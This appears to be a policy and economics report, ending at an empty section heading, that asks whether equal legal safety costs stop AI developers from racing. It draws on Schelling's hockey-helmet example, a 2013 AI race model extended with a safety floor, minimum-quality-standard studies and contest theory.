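# Do equal safety costs remove AI developers' incentive to race?

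## What are equal safety costs supposed to change?

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and each tries to release stronger models before the others. They also test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, look for faults in its behavior, and sometimes hold back a release until they have fixed what they found. This safety work takes staff, computing power and weeks of time. Many supporters of AI laws argue that competition pushes companies to do too little safety work, and that a legal minimum for everyone would reduce that pressure.

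Such a minimum is a safety floor: a level of safety effort or performance that every developer must meet by law or binding agreement. A floor is binding when it lies above what at least some developers would choose without it. (A floor that everyone already clears changes nothing.) The equalization argument is the claim that a safety floor ends corner-cutting because no developer is then at a disadvantage for being careful. It runs like this:

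1. Safety costs a developer something.
2. A developer that bears the cost loses ground to a rival that doesn't.
3. Every developer can see this coming, so every developer cuts, including those that would rather not.
4. A floor makes all of them bear the cost. The careful developer no longer loses ground, and the reason for cutting disappears.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how cuts to safety spending spread. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race improves and every rival's gets worse, which gives the rivals a reason to cut as well. Once all of them have cut, they stand roughly where they would have stood had all of them been careful, but their systems are more dangerous.

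In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argues for his own bill on the most expensive AI models, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. He imagines a Company A that tests for six months and a Company B that tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so next time it tests for three months too, then two, then one. Bores writes that thanks to minimum standards in cybersecurity, "companies do not face competitive pressure to cut corners," and that the bill would apply the same solution to AI.

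Bores's remedy doesn't quite address his example, though. By his account, the bill would require each company to write, publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, and hold back any model that its own tests showed to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. None of these requirements sets how long testing must last, so Company B could publish a plan with three months of testing and follow it.

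*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives an economic version of the argument. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) announced the paper, its dean, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, said that firms may sometimes support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety." This is more cautious than Bores's claim, because the pressure falls in some circumstances but need not vanish. "Common constraints" also covers more than a safety floor, since it includes rules that slow everybody's research.

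### Schelling's hockey players

Ice hockey is the strongest case for the equalization argument. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of choices that affect other people, with this example. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick, Newsweek reported that players would still not choose to wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." He added that if the league made everyone wear one, "nobody would mind."

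Retellings make players' support for a helmet rule seem clearer than it is. According to a 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling, players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favor a helmet rule in secret ballots, but the column cites no particular ballot. The player in Newsweek promised only to accept a rule, which is weaker than wanting one. In a February 2005 interview, which Aaron Steelman published as *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling called the episode a good example of a situation in which "everyone might wish to be compelled" to do what they would not do alone.

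A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or frighten opponents more, and so improve his team's odds. Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 1 point to a player, and playing bareheaded against a helmeted opponent gains him 2 points and loses the opponent 2. Each cell below shows the player's points first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent plays bareheaded |
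|---|---|---|
| **Player wears a helmet** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player plays bareheaded** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player does better without a helmet whether the opponent wears one (2 rather than 1) or not (0 rather than −1). The opponent reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when both could have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both go bareheaded is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only his own choice, even though both would be better off if they both changed.

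Trust can't fix the problem either, at least with these numbers. Let *p* be the player's estimate of the chance that the opponent will wear a helmet. Wearing one earns the player an average of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 points. Going without earns *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*. Going without is better by exactly 1 point whatever *p* is, so even a player who is certain that the opponent will wear a helmet still goes without. Schelling places the prisoner's dilemma among the situations that call for coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way of tying people's choices together. He distinguishes these from situations in which a better set of choices would hold by itself once everyone expected it. In this example, the league needs a penalty worth more than 1 point, applied every time.

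The rule leaves only the top left cell, where both players have the protection of a helmet. Neither has the 2-point edge, because a player gets it only by going bareheaded against an opponent who wears a helmet. Schelling says at the start of the paper that he is dealing with either-or choices and leaving questions of degree aside. A helmet is either on or off, so once both players comply, neither can gain an edge through helmet use.

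The helmet rule stopped players from competing by going bareheaded, but they still want to win. They skate and check as hard as before, and perhaps harder. *Chasing the Cup*, a review of spinal cord injuries in hockey, links head protection to a possible rise in catastrophic spine injuries, partly because padding shifts force to the neck and partly because protective gear makes players feel invincible.

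Schelling also noticed that a helmet rule has a benefit largely unrelated to competitive advantage. Bobby Hull, a Chicago hockey star, had said that players went without helmets out of vanity. Schelling observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The same could be true in AI if investors saw a voluntary delay as a sign of weakness but a compulsory one as routine. A mandatory safety floor would then help careful developers even where safety cost them almost nothing.

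AI executives have sounded much like the player in Newsweek. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a halt to development as long as all his rivals stopped as well, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The two men would accept a pause, in which every developer stops. A safety floor requires much less, because each developer must take certain precautions but may otherwise go as fast as it can.

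### What the first to arrive can win

Whether a safety floor works like a helmet rule therefore depends on what else developers are competing for. The prize is how much more a developer gains by reaching a goal before its rivals than by reaching it at the same time. Much of the prize may be first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from arriving earlier. Its usual sources, according to Askell and colleagues, are patents and secrets that keep a product ahead, customers who find switching a nuisance, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers.

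A race is winner-take-all if the first to arrive gets the whole prize, however small the lead. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI development increasingly resembles such a contest, although a runner-up can usually get some of the rewards they name, such as market share, talent and a say in industry standards. Askell and colleagues assume only that the winner takes more than the rest. They also concede that first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better. There may also be no finish line, in which case developers would race perpetually to stay ahead. The equalization argument doesn't depend on any particular size of prize, but a bigger prize leaves developers more reason to hurry after a safety floor has equalized their costs.

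### Four things that safety can cost

Safety work can take a developer's money and time, reduce its product's performance and lower its chance of winning the prize. Bores's example combines several of these losses, since Company A spends months on safety and loses customers. They are worth separating because a minimum safety standard equalizes some of them across developers better than others.

Money is the only cost that a safety floor is certain to equalize. If the law requires a set of tests and the authorities enforce it, no developer can save money by skipping them, though the same expense is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. The sums look small. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on safety bills of the kind Bores proposed, Scott Alexander estimated that the tests would cost a large developer about $25 million,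 or about 0.1 percent of the at least $25 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 percent.

If those figures are roughly right, money can't be what drives developers to cut corners. No company would lose a race by spending a thousandth of its training budget on testing, so a minimum standard that equalised only testing costs would remove a disadvantage that hardly existed.

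So the argument has to rest mainly on time. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Strange Loop Canon's reply to Alexander, argues that safety work costs little money but causes long delays. It compares this to Facebook's legal department, which has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but which it says strains the business by far more than 2.5 percent. The essay doesn't measure that strain, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a cheap review can still hold up expensive work.

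A floor only partly equalizes the time that safety takes. It can require three months of testing from everyone, which would stop Company B from launching early by testing less, but it can't ensure that those months set everyone back equally. A company with an experienced testing team may keep working on its next model during testing, while a rival has to pull engineers off its own. Even an equal delay doesn't change the order in which developers finish. If one developer would have finished in month 10 and another in month 11, three months of required testing moves them to months 13 and 14, and the leader is still a month ahead.

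Lost performance is the safety cost that varies most with the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that must drive more slowly to be safe. A common speed limit would stop any company from selling faster, more dangerous cars. But it would most disadvantage a company whose cars could have gone faster safely, and it wouldn't affect one whose cars were already slow. Their other example is a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties. A ban on such systems would apply to every company but would reduce revenue only for those that had planned to sell them.

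Skipping safety tests can also raise a developer's chance of winning the prize. Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100, and one of them will get all of it. Each starts with a 50 percent chance, worth 50. If one skips its safety tests while the other does them, its chance rises to 60 percent. Skipping is then worth 10, which may be far more than the tests cost, and the careful developer loses 10. A minimum safety standard for both developers prevents this and returns each to a 50 percent chance. So far, it works like a helmet rule in hockey, which stops players from gaining an advantage by going without one.

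But a developer has other ways to raise its chance to 60 percent. It can hire more researchers, buy more chips, or move people to capability research from safety work the law does not require. Each of these is worth the same 10 points after the floor as before it, because the prize is still 100 and one developer will still win it. The hockey player had only one advantage to give up, playing without a helmet, and the league could easily see whether he wore one.

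Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that agree not to compete by cutting safety will not necessarily stop competing in research and development. They cite the pharmaceutical industry as an example of what is still possible. Getting to market sooner is valuable there, yet companies generally do not race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

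## Do developers stop at the required level of safety or go beyond it?

The law sets only a minimum level of safety, and developers can exceed it, for example by testing a model for longer. If they cut corners only because a more careless rival could overtake them, some might do more than the law requires, because the legal minimum limits how careless that rival can be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. It treats AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side values relative capability over safety, and concludes that rivals "rationally drive alignment toward the minimum viable floor." (Alignment is the work of keeping an AI system's behavior in line with what people want.) That floor is the least that still works, which need not be the legal minimum, but by the same logic every developer would do only what the law requires.

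A model from 2013 can produce either result. Which one comes out depends on what developers know about their own strength and their rivals'.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins, however small the margin.

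The winner's safety level, *s*, is also the chance that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s* the AI causes a disaster, and every team gets 0. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the race is winner-take-all. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at *e* = 0.4, a firm regards a rival's success as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures the prize, which is the difference in payoff between winning safely and having another team win safely.

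Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.3 and 0.4. The weaker team wins by being reckless, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. When the maximum capability *μ* is large, teams tend to be far apart in capability, so skimping on safety seldom changes the winner.

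Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know, but they don't consider a legal minimum. This report adds one by requiring every team to choose a safety level of at least *f*, and assumes for now that nobody can cheat.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Teams may not know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

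Because the teams are identical, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team might consider cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win gains it *es*. The total gain is *ε* × *es*/*μ*.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that event its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

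The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, each team chooses full safety. If there are three teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

With a required minimum safety level of 0.7, every team moves up to 0.7 and the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent, but no team goes higher. At 0.7, each team has a one-in-three chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.233. A team that raised its safety to 0.8 on its own would win only 27 percent of the time, and its average payoff would fall to 0.217.

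The teams want to cut safety below the floor. The gain from cutting minus the loss is *es*/*μ* − 1/*n* for each unit of safety. This net incentive is zero at the old equilibrium of 0.5, but it is 0.13 at a floor of 0.7 and 0.27 at a floor of 0.9. It grows with the floor because a safer winning project is more likely to succeed, so a team loses more by coming second.

All three teams still gain from the safety floor. It raises their average payoff from 0.167 to 0.233, so they would vote for it. The floor also prevents safety from falling when more teams compete. Six teams would choose a safety level of 0.25 without a floor, but with a floor of 0.7 they choose 0.7, just as three teams do. No team goes beyond the required level, though, and every team would choose less safety if the law allowed it.

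### When each team knows only its own strength

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' can judge how likely it is to be ahead, so strong teams choose more safety than weak ones.

With *e* = 1, each team faces the same problem as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid. A team's capability corresponds to the item's value to it, its score to its bid, and the safety it keeps to its profit if it wins. With two teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, each team bids half its capability and keeps the other half as safety. A safety floor resembles a rule that bidders must keep a profit of at least *f*. Weak bidders then have to bid less, so strong bidders, who only need to beat them, can bid less too.

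This follows from the algebra, where *x* is a team's capability, *s*′ is how fast safety rises with capability, and *k* is *e*(*n* − 1), which grows with the prize and the number of rivals.

1. A team wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)^(*n* − 1). Cutting safety by *ε* costs it *ε* times that probability, because its AI is less likely to work if it wins.
2. The cut also lets it overtake rivals who are slightly stronger. Scores rise by 1 − *s*′ for each unit of capability, so the cut reaches rivals who are stronger by up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′). The chance of winning rises by that distance times (*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2)/*μ*^(*n* − 1), and each extra win is again worth *es*.
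3. When the gain equals the loss, most of the terms cancel and leave *s*′ = 1 − *ks*/*x*.
4. Every solution has the form *s* = *x*/(*k* + 1) + *C*/*x*^*k*, where *C* is a constant. Without a floor, *C* has to be 0, since any other value would send the safety of the weakest teams toward infinity or below zero. That leaves the answer Armstrong and colleagues give, *s* = *x*/(*k* + 1).
5. With a floor, the weakest teams all sit at *f*, so *s*′ is 0 among them. They would like to cut further as long as *kf* is greater than *x*. Every team with a capability below *kf* therefore stays at the floor. For stronger teams the general solution takes over, and it has to begin at *f* when *x* = *kf*, which fixes *C*.

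A team with a capability above *kf* therefore chooses

*s* = *x*/(*k* + 1) + (*f*/(*k* + 1)) × (*kf*/*x*)^*k*,

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The first part is what the team would have chosen without a floor. The second part is always positive, so every team above the floor is also safer than it would have been without one.

With two teams, *e* = *μ* = 1 and a floor of 0.4, the formula becomes *s* = *x*/2 + 0.08/*x* for any team with a capability above 0.4.

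| Team's capability | Safety without a floor | Safety with a floor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Without the law, the team with a capability of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.30, well under the legal minimum. Once the law binds both the team and its rival, the team chooses more than the minimum.

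The chance of disaster is calculated by averaging the winner's safety over all the capabilities a winner might have. The risk is 66.7 percent without the floor and 52.8 percent with it. If teams below 0.4 had moved up to it and nothing else had changed, the risk would have fallen only to 58.1 percent. More than a third of the improvement therefore comes from changes that the law doesn't require teams to make.

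This works much less well in a crowded race. Suppose each team in the earlier race, with three teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 and a floor of 0.7, knows its own capability. Here *k* is 2, so every team with a capability below 1.4 stays at the floor. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.703. In general, no team goes above the floor once *f* reaches *μ*/(*e*(*n* − 1)). For five teams with *e* = *μ* = 1, that happens at a floor of 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. A lower *e* would leave more room for restraint, and Bova and colleagues show that sharing the prize among the teams has the same effect.

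### When everyone can see the leader

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team knows its exact lead, *Δ*, over the runner-up. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's.

Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of *s*. The runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore does better by undercutting the leader if *es* is greater than *Δ*, so the leader can go no higher than *Δ*/*e* without being undercut. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.7, so *Δ* = 0.2, and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its victory carries an 80 percent chance of disaster even though it is plainly the stronger team.

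The runner-up causes this danger even though it doesn't win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the runner-up chooses a safety level (1 − *e*) times the leader's. When *e* = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, so the leader has to stay reckless.

A safety floor *f* removes that threat because the runner-up can't go below it. The runner-up's best possible score is then its own capability minus *f*. Against that score, the leader wins with a safety level just below *f* + *Δ* and loses with one above *f* + *Δ*. The leader therefore chooses the larger of *Δ*/*e* and *f* + *Δ*, up to a limit of 1. With a floor of 0.4, the leader in the example raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 40 percent.

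When the prize is small, the leader may choose more safety than the floor requires. At *e* = 0.25, the leader, with the same lead of 0.2, chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the runner-up chooses 0.6. A floor of 0.4 therefore changes neither choice.

The next table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams with *e* = *μ* = 1. "Bare compliance" means teams below the floor move up to it and the others keep their safety levels unchanged.

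| What teams know | No floor | Floor of 0.4, bare compliance | Floor of 0.4, equilibrium | Floor of 0.6, bare compliance | Floor of 0.6, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Their own only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| Everyone's | 66.7% | 52.8% | 28.8% | 37.9% | 13.9% |

The race is safest when capabilities are unknown if there is no required level of safety, but with either of these requirements it is safest when everyone's capability is public. Nearly all of this change occurs because leading developers go beyond the required level.

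### Spending a lead on safety

All these teams face the same rule and give up one point of score for each point of safety. Because this tradeoff is the same for every team, it can't explain why some of them go above the floor, which happens because the teams differ in strength. A team that knows it is stronger would like to give up some of its lead for more safety, because it would lose everything it had won in a disaster. Without a floor it can't, since a weaker team could drop its own precautions and catch up. The floor limits how far a weaker team can catch up this way, so the stronger team does more testing.

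A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't count on having a lead. It knows only that slightly less safety slightly raises its chance of winning. The required minimum level of safety doesn't change that trade-off, and it makes winning more valuable.

Evenly matched teams also do no more than required, even when everything is public. With *Δ* = 0, the leader's formula gives exactly *f*, the required minimum, whereas without a floor they would choose zero safety. Close races are more likely with more competitors, because the average gap between the top two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* = 1, that is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. So the model predicts the least restraint in a race among several similar companies and the most when one is comfortably ahead.

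Luck also weakens the effect, because a developer whose lead no longer guarantees victory gives up less of it for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the top scorer always wins. They replace it with a contest between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65 percent chance of winning. With that decisiveness, *e* = 1 and a safety floor of 0.4, a leader ahead by 0.2 in capability chooses a safety level of about 0.49, compared with 0.60 if the top score always won. A leader ahead by 0.05 stays at the floor.

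Real developers probably know their own strength and have partial knowledge of their rivals'. They can test each other's released models, but not the ones a rival is still using privately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this gap between deployed and internal capabilities as a separate problem, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival can respond. A company that seems to be a few months ahead of its rivals may not be, and managers who suspect this will be slow to use the lead for extra testing.

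### Sellers and polluters under a minimum standard

Economists have studied the same question for ordinary products. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that compete on both quality and price. A minimum standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, which narrows the quality gap between them and high-quality sellers and increases price competition. The high-quality sellers would have met the standard anyway, but they also raise their quality to restore some of the gap.

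So the best firms go further above the minimum, as in the AI race, but for a nearly opposite reason. Ronnen's high-quality seller improves because its rivals have come closer in quality, whereas the leader in the AI race becomes safer because its rival can't come any closer. Ronnen's mechanism also needs customers who notice quality and pay for it. That may hold for an AI model that leaks private data or gives dangerous medical advice. It seems less likely to hold for a small chance of catastrophe, which falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

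The best firms don't always respond this way either. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) also finds that both the better and the worse of two firms improve under a standard. But if the better firm can commit to a quality level before the government writes the rule, it induces the regulator to choose a weaker standard, and society ends up worse off. In *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013), a moderately strict standard always leads the firm with lower costs to reduce its quality, though it can raise the other firm's. The paper concludes that the effects depend on how similar the products are, how far the firms' costs differ and how they divide the market. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether a standard will lead the careful firm to raise or lower its safety.

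There is some evidence that firms go beyond legal requirements when regulators enforce them. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) studied plants whose discharges the law limits. Many that were already below their limit cut their discharges further when regulators issued fines, even when the fines fell on other plants. A likely reason is that discharges vary from week to week, so a plant that fears a fine keeps a margin for bad weeks. An AI developer whose model might pass a safety test one day and fail it the next would have a similar reason to aim above the required level, whether or not it was ahead in a race, as long as a fine was likely.

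A safety floor can also fail because it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share the revenue. If a weak floor applies only to the second company, the final product can be less safe than with no floor, because the builder can stop investing in safety, knowing that the law will make the other company bring the product up to the minimum. Suitable floors on both companies can make the product safer and better than no regulation would, because each can then count on the other's work. The model covers partners rather than competitors, but a frontier developer has both, and a rule that applies equally to every rival may still let each of them push safety work onto its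 customers.

### Repeated play, evasion and research effort

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers choose again with every release and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh classify the 2013 model as a game with once-and-for-all decisions, and build a model in which two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger starts when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety knowledge is. At levels in between, either can happen. The threat that a rival will go back to racing can also keep a firm at a slower pace. This restraint doesn't depend on a minimum safety requirement, so a model with a single choice may understate how much restraint developers can sustain. Such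 a model may also overstate it, since Fudenberg and Koh find that the slower pace is harder to sustain when firms take longer to see each other's progress.

The model with a floor also assumes that every team obeys. If one of the three teams that know nobody's capability cheats in secret while the others comply, its best move under a floor of 0.7 is to drop to about 0.6, which raises its average payoff by 0.007. Under a floor of 0.9, its best move is to drop to about 0.7, which raises its payoff by 0.026, nearly four times as much. A penalty just large enough to deter cheating under a modest floor will therefore fail under a strict one. Secret cheating would also undermine the restraint of a stronger team, which could be safer only because it relied on the floor to restrain its rival.

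The 2013 model's most important omission for the equalization argument is that developers cannot choose how much research to do. Chance fixes each team's capability before the race starts, and a team can go faster only by giving up safety. A floor on safety therefore also limits speed, whereas a real company at the floor could still buy chips or hire researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the reverse case, in which safety effort is fixed and each developer chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce restraint. In the 2013 model, a floor lets a strong developer be more careful because its rival has no other way to speed up. That reason no longer holds if the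 rival can increase its research effort.

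## Which kinds of equal cost slow a race?

Once developers can buy speed with chips and researchers, a safety rule slows them only if it changes how much speed is worth buying. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 that only one of them can win. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the economics of such competitions, writes a competitor's payoff as its chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost of its effort. Here the effort is speed. If a developer chooses a speed of *x*, pays *m* for each unit of it and also pays a safety bill of *F*, its average payoff is

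100 × (its chance of winning) − *mx* − *F*.

A fixed safety cost, *F*, is the same at any speed, as the fee for an annual audit might be. A developer keeps spending on speed until the next unit would cost more than it adds to expected winnings. Because the developer pays *F* however fast it goes, *F* does not affect that choice.

In a Tullock contest, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the combined speed. If speed costs both developers 1 per unit, each buys 25 units and makes an average profit of 50 − 25 = 25. A fixed safety bill of 10 for each developer cuts that profit to 15, but each still buys 25 units. Only a bill above 25 would change how much speed they buy, because at least one developer would then do better to leave the race.

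A cost that rises with speed does slow developers. Suppose the law requires extra testing for each unit of speed, which doubles the price per unit from 1 to 2. Each developer still spends 25 but buys 12.5 units instead of 25, so their combined speed falls from 50 to 25.

Real safety rules impose both kinds of cost. Writing and publishing a safety plan, as Bores's bill requires, costs about the same however fast a developer works, but testing every new model costs more for a developer that releases more models.

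### When the careless developer has to pay as much as the careful one

The equalization argument assumes that developers start with unequal costs. For example, each unit of speed might cost a careless developer 1 and a careful one 3, until a rule raises the careless developer's cost to 3. Whether the developers then slow down depends on how speed affects their chances of winning.

In the lottery, an extra unit of speed raises a developer's chance of winning by its rival's speed divided by *S*², where *S* is the combined speed. Each developer therefore buys speed until 100 × (rival's speed)/*S*² equals its own price per unit. Adding the two developers' conditions gives 100/*S* = *m*₁ + *m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their prices, so *S* = 100/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). The rule raises the sum of the prices from 4 to 6, which lowers the combined speed from 100/4 = 25 to 100/6 = 16.7.

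Now suppose the faster developer always wins, however small its lead. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. No pair of fixed speeds can last, since the slower developer would want either to edge past its rival or to save its money. Each has to be unpredictable, and the equilibrium fixes how unpredictable:

1. The careful developer never goes faster than 33.3, which would cost it the whole prize. The careless one could win for certain by going a hair faster, at a cost of 33.3, so it can count on a profit of 66.7. The careful developer can expect a profit of 0.
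2. For the careful developer to make exactly 0 at every speed *x* it might choose, the chance that the careless one is slower than *x* must be 3*x*/100. The careless developer's speed is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 33.3, and averages 16.7.
3. For the careless developer to make 66.7 at every speed, the chance that the careful one is slower than *x* must be (66.7 + *x*)/100. The careful developer therefore gives up two times in three and otherwise picks any speed up to 33.3. Its average is 5.6.

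The combined speed averages 22.2. When both pay 3, each picks a speed at random between 0 and 33.3, with every speed equally likely, and the average combined speed rises to 33.3.

Mealem and Nitzan's *Discrimination in Contests* gives general formulas that produce the same totals. If two competitors value the prize at *v*₁ and *v*₂, with *v*₁ ≥ *v*₂, and effort costs 1 per unit, total effort is *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂) in the lottery and *v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(2*v*₁) in the all-pay auction. These competitors differ in how much they value the prize rather than in what they pay for effort, but *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) explains that the two differences are equivalent. A developer that pays 3 per unit of effort for a prize of 100 behaves like one that pays 1 per unit for a prize of 33.3.

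| | Lottery, before the rule | Lottery, after | Faster always wins, before | Faster always wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer's average speed | 18.8 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Careful developer's average speed | 6.3 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Combined speed | 25.0 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Careful developer's chance of winning | 25% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Careful developer's average profit | 6.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |

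The careful developer speeds up in both contests because it now has a better chance against its rival. In the lottery, the careless developer slows down by much more. When the faster developer always wins, the careless one doesn't slow down on average. Speed has become three times as expensive for it, but its rival no longer gives up most of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues call a weak competitor's tendency to give up the discouragement effect. Contests are often leveled to remove this effect, but when the technology is dangerous, discouragement has the advantage of keeping the race slow.

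According to the equalization argument, equal safety costs also help the careful developer. In the lottery, they quadruple its profit. In the all-pay auction, they triple its chance of winning, but it spends everything it gains on going faster.

Combined speed may not be the right measure of danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's technology determines the risk of disaster. By that measure, the two contests still have opposite results, with the faster developer's average speed falling from 18.8 to 8.3 in the lottery and rising from 18.5 to 22.2 in the all-pay auction.

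A stricter rule could slow even the all-pay auction. If both developers had a cost of 4.5 per unit, their combined speed would return to 22.2, and any higher cost would reduce it further. But 4.5 is 50% more than the careful developer's cost before the rule. Requiring everyone to match the most careful developer's existing practice would make this race faster.

### How much luck it takes

Neither contest describes AI exactly. Luck probably matters less in an AI race than in the lottery, but it still matters, as it does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues and the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

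Chowdhury and colleagues describe a family of contests that runs from the lottery to the all-pay auction. Each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its speed raised to a power *r*, so a developer twice as fast as its rival has odds of 2^*r* to 1. The contest is a lottery when *r* = 1 and approaches the all-pay auction as *r* grows without limit. The next table applies the equilibria they describe to the careless and careful developers.

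| *r* | Chance of winning when twice as fast | Combined speed before the rule | Combined speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 1.25 | 70% | 26.9 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| No limit | 100% | 22.2 | 33.3 |

The rule's effect reverses at an *r* of about 1.44, where a developer that is twice as fast wins 73 percent of the time. So equal costs can speed up a race even when luck still plays a large part in it. Nobody can measure the odds in AI precisely enough to tell 67 percent from 74, so it is hard to predict even whether such a rule would slow a race or speed it up.

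Mealem and Nitzan point out that a competitor's chance of winning the lottery can also be interpreted as its share of a prize that competitors divide. This interpretation is more favorable to the equalization argument. If AI developers split a market roughly in proportion to their speed, making the careless one pay as much as the careful one slows them down, as it does in the lottery.

### When the prize is near

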